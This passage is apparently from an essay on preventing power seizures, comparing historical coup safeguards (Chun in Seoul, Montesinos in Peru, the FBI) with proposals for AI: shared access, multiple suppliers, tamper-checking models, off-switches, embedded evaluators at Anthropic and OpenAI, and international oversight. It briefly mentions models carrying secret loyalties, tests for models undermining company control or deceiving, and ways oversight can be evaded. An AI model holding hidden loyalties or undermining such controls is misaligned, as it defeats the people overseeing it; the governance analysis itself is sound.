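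This helps to explain why several forces under separate commanders in Seoul did not stop Chun in 1979. Many of the officers belonged to his network and could expect promotion if he won. South Korea's new counterintelligence bodies will be useful rivals only if their chiefs would lose something by going along with a plot.

Counterbalancing has serious drawbacks. It does not deter coup attempts, and creating a new force is associated with a higher risk of one in the following year, probably because the army resents the competition. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, notes that rulers may instead create new forces because they already fear a coup, an explanation the data cannot rule out. The higher risk was associated with new militias and intelligence services, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no significant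 link to it. The case studies fit this pattern only partly. Rulers in Cuba and Sierra Leone built up paramilitary police and survived, and Mali's president fell after creating a militia, but Ghana's president also fell after creating a guard.

The result for intelligence services and the evidence that secret police make coups less likely could both be true, although they seem contradictory. A new service threatens the army's position before it has recruited many informants, while an established one can detect plots. The datasets also count different organisations, since many intelligence services do not use violence against political opponents.

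Armed rivals can also turn a coup into a war. In the Dominican Republic, the 1963 coup was bloodless, but the 1965 coup escalated into civil war. De Bruin found that such escalation is more likely where an armed counterweight exists. A ruler who sets one up therefore accepts a greater chance of a coup attempt, and of a bloodier one, in return for a better chance of surviving it. In a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, a scholar who had worked on the same question was "unimpressed" with counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. The reviewer also wanted to see whether other measures of counterbalancing gave the same results.

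De Bruin limits the findings to traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States, and they do not cover self-coups. A president who commands all the rival forces has much less to fear from them, so the evidence for dividing power among agencies is stronger as a safeguard against an officer like Chun than against a president like Yoon.

### Term limits, legislatures, divided custody and the press

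Term limits do little except prevent one person from building up files and loyal staff over decades. A ten-year limit would have ended Hoover's directorship in 1934, but it would not have affected Chun, who took control of the army nine months after becoming head of the command, or Montesinos, who held no post that a limit could apply to.

Legislatures produced the best single result, in Seoul in 2024, but they can act only while they are open and independent. Fujimori closed one Peruvian Congress, and Montesinos bought a majority in a later one. The American Congress stayed open but knew too little about the FBI to ask the right questions until activists stole the evidence. Legislatures could take simple precautions, such as arranging to meet elsewhere or vote remotely if soldiers block the entrance.

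Control of the American atomic arsenal stayed divided throughout the country's nuclear monopoly, but nobody tried to end the division. In Seoul in 1979, officers ignored an American general's operational control over their units. Physical possession may explain the difference, since the Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs itself. AI companies today are closer to the commission's position than to the general's, because they hold the models that the NSA wants to examine.

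In both Peru and the United States, the press exposed abuses that other institutions had missed, but only after the abuses had gone on for years and someone had taken the documents or recordings. Publicity is a weak safeguard against a fast seizure of power, and those who succeed can censor the newspapers, as Chun's group did in 1980.

### Sharing access and using several suppliers

An AI project could move faster than any of these institutions, so most proposals try to prevent one group from gaining a large advantage. Forethought recommends giving many independent people access to the strongest systems. If a company's executives have an AI adviser that is better at strategy than any human, then the company's board, its auditors and legislators from every major party should have the same adviser.

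The main objection is that wider access to AI spreads dangerous tools. A system that can design weapons could help a terrorist as easily as a legislator resisting a coup. Forethought responds by proposing different access rules for each ability. It would make AI that is skilled at strategy and general office work widely available, ideally to the public. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to the systems that do AI research, to spot tampering. Weapons design would stay restricted, and several government bodies would monitor its use.

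This is a sensible compromise, but the categories overlap. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it, so a company given a hacking tool for defence could use it to attack. Equal access to a model can also leave people with unequal capabilities, because someone with a thousand times as much computing power to run it will get much better results. Someone also has to choose the recipients. If the White House approves the lists of early users, as CNBC's sources said in July, a president could leave out the people the policy is supposed to strengthen.

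Buying AI from several suppliers would limit the damage from a hidden fault or a secret loyalty in one company's systems. Forethought wants armies to use AI from more than one independent project. Two weapons makers would not be enough if both used the same AI model to design their products, because one compromised model could affect both. Rival systems could also monitor each other in important jobs.

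Using several suppliers also gives thieves more targets. De Bruin's research suggests that a company may have little reason to resist a new ruler if it expects to keep its government contracts. Suppliers could probably be relied on to resist only if they answered to different owners, and ideally to different governments.

### Rules that bind the people in charge

Ordinary security measures protect a company from junior staff and outsiders, and Forethought wants them to protect it from the chief executive too. Several people would have to approve any use of a model that lacks safeguards, and different teams would control different stages of its development. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store copies in several places, so that anyone could check whether someone had altered it. A team of testers would try to defeat these safeguards, as an executive planning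 a coup might.

The AI systems would also have to obey the law, refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into a later model, and alert independent people if somebody asked for help with a coup. Forethought suggests that no one person should command enough military AI systems to seize power, and that each system should have an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgement. More tentatively, it suggests a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

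Forethought sees a real risk that a powerful leader could remove these safeguards, but gives several reasons to think they would still help. A company cannot cancel government oversight by itself, and a government cannot easily change limits that a supplier has built into its product. Staff are more likely to object to the removal of a rule if they understand it and it has not slowed their work. Some leaders might also consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose.

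The historical cases most clearly support the first of these reasons. Fujimori could restore the intelligence law by decree once he had closed Congress, and a future South Korean president could undo the 2026 reform by decree. A rule protects best when changing it requires the agreement of someone the leader cannot dismiss. Company policies fail this test, while laws pass it more often but take longer to adopt.

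Even a rule that nobody removes will sometimes be unclear. If AI systems then followed the intentions of the people who wrote the rule, those people would have too much power. If the systems deferred to a committee, the committee could use them to stage a coup. Human courts do not pose this danger, because soldiers would ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. Forethought has no complete solution but recommends testing the rules in advance on a very large number of strange cases.

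### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September.

Anthropic began this arrangement in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets outsiders examine the evidence and report their conclusions because it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require some redactions.

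METR soon had to work within that limit. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which outsiders would need to know to notice a runaway lead. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question because they cannot check it.

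OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the company's first assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that such limited access does not meet Altman's pledge.

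Critics doubt that evaluators can restrain a company that invited them in. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. The comparison with banks is weak on this point, because a bank supervisor's powers come from the law and the bank cannot revoke them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Apollo Research, also an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that without enough access, resources and influence on decisions, the evaluations "may not amount to much".

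The evaluators have another weakness as protection against capture. Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave, and an executive's misuse of an obedient model would not show up as a fault in the model. Evaluators could be most useful as witnesses, because those on site might still notice that a few leaders had stopped sharing their best system. An executive planning something improper could end their access, but if the evaluators are free to say so publicly, their removal would be a warning. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, which makes such a warning more likely.

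### A board for a central project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how to run a single AGI project under the US government, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or block important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. An internal audit team would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Another division would prepare for emergencies, including an internal power grab.

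Staff could raise objections through a formal dissent channel, with a representative speaking for them to keep them anonymous. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

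In 1979 any government official could write a CRITIC message, but only the NSA could send it on. If an AI project copied that arrangement for its warning channel, whoever controlled the last step could hold back a warning about themselves, much as Chun could with rumours in the South Korean army. Warnings would be safer if they went to the board, Congress and the auditors at the same time.

The usual objection to a board is that it may have authority only on paper, as the official head of Peru's intelligence service did. Technical experts may also be poor at recognising a political manoeuvre, even if they are good at judging a model. A board would be stronger if the president could not dismiss its members and if it physically controlled something the project needed, such as one of the keys required to start a large training run.

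### International bodies that others can check

An international project would be harder for one president to capture, but the Baruch Plan left open who would restrain the international body. Forethought suggests that allied governments could help oversee a national project, and cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else without each other's consent. The precedent is not very encouraging, because Congress stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain three years later.

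A more ambitious design would place most of the world's advanced computing power in a few secure facilities under an international organisation. The organisation could cut off a country that broke the rules, and member countries would keep their own means of shutting the facilities down. Anyone who captured the organisation's leadership would then need the members' consent to run the facilities for long.

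But if many governments each hold an off-switch, any one of them could easily misuse it, stopping everyone's work to win an unrelated dispute or protect its own secret project. Requiring several countries to act together would reduce that danger but make it harder to stop a captured body quickly. Inspectors might also miss work done outside the shared facilities, especially if developers learn to train strong models on smaller, scattered sets of computers. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran a weapons programme that employed about 40,000 people. Western intelligence services did not grasp its size until defectors described it.
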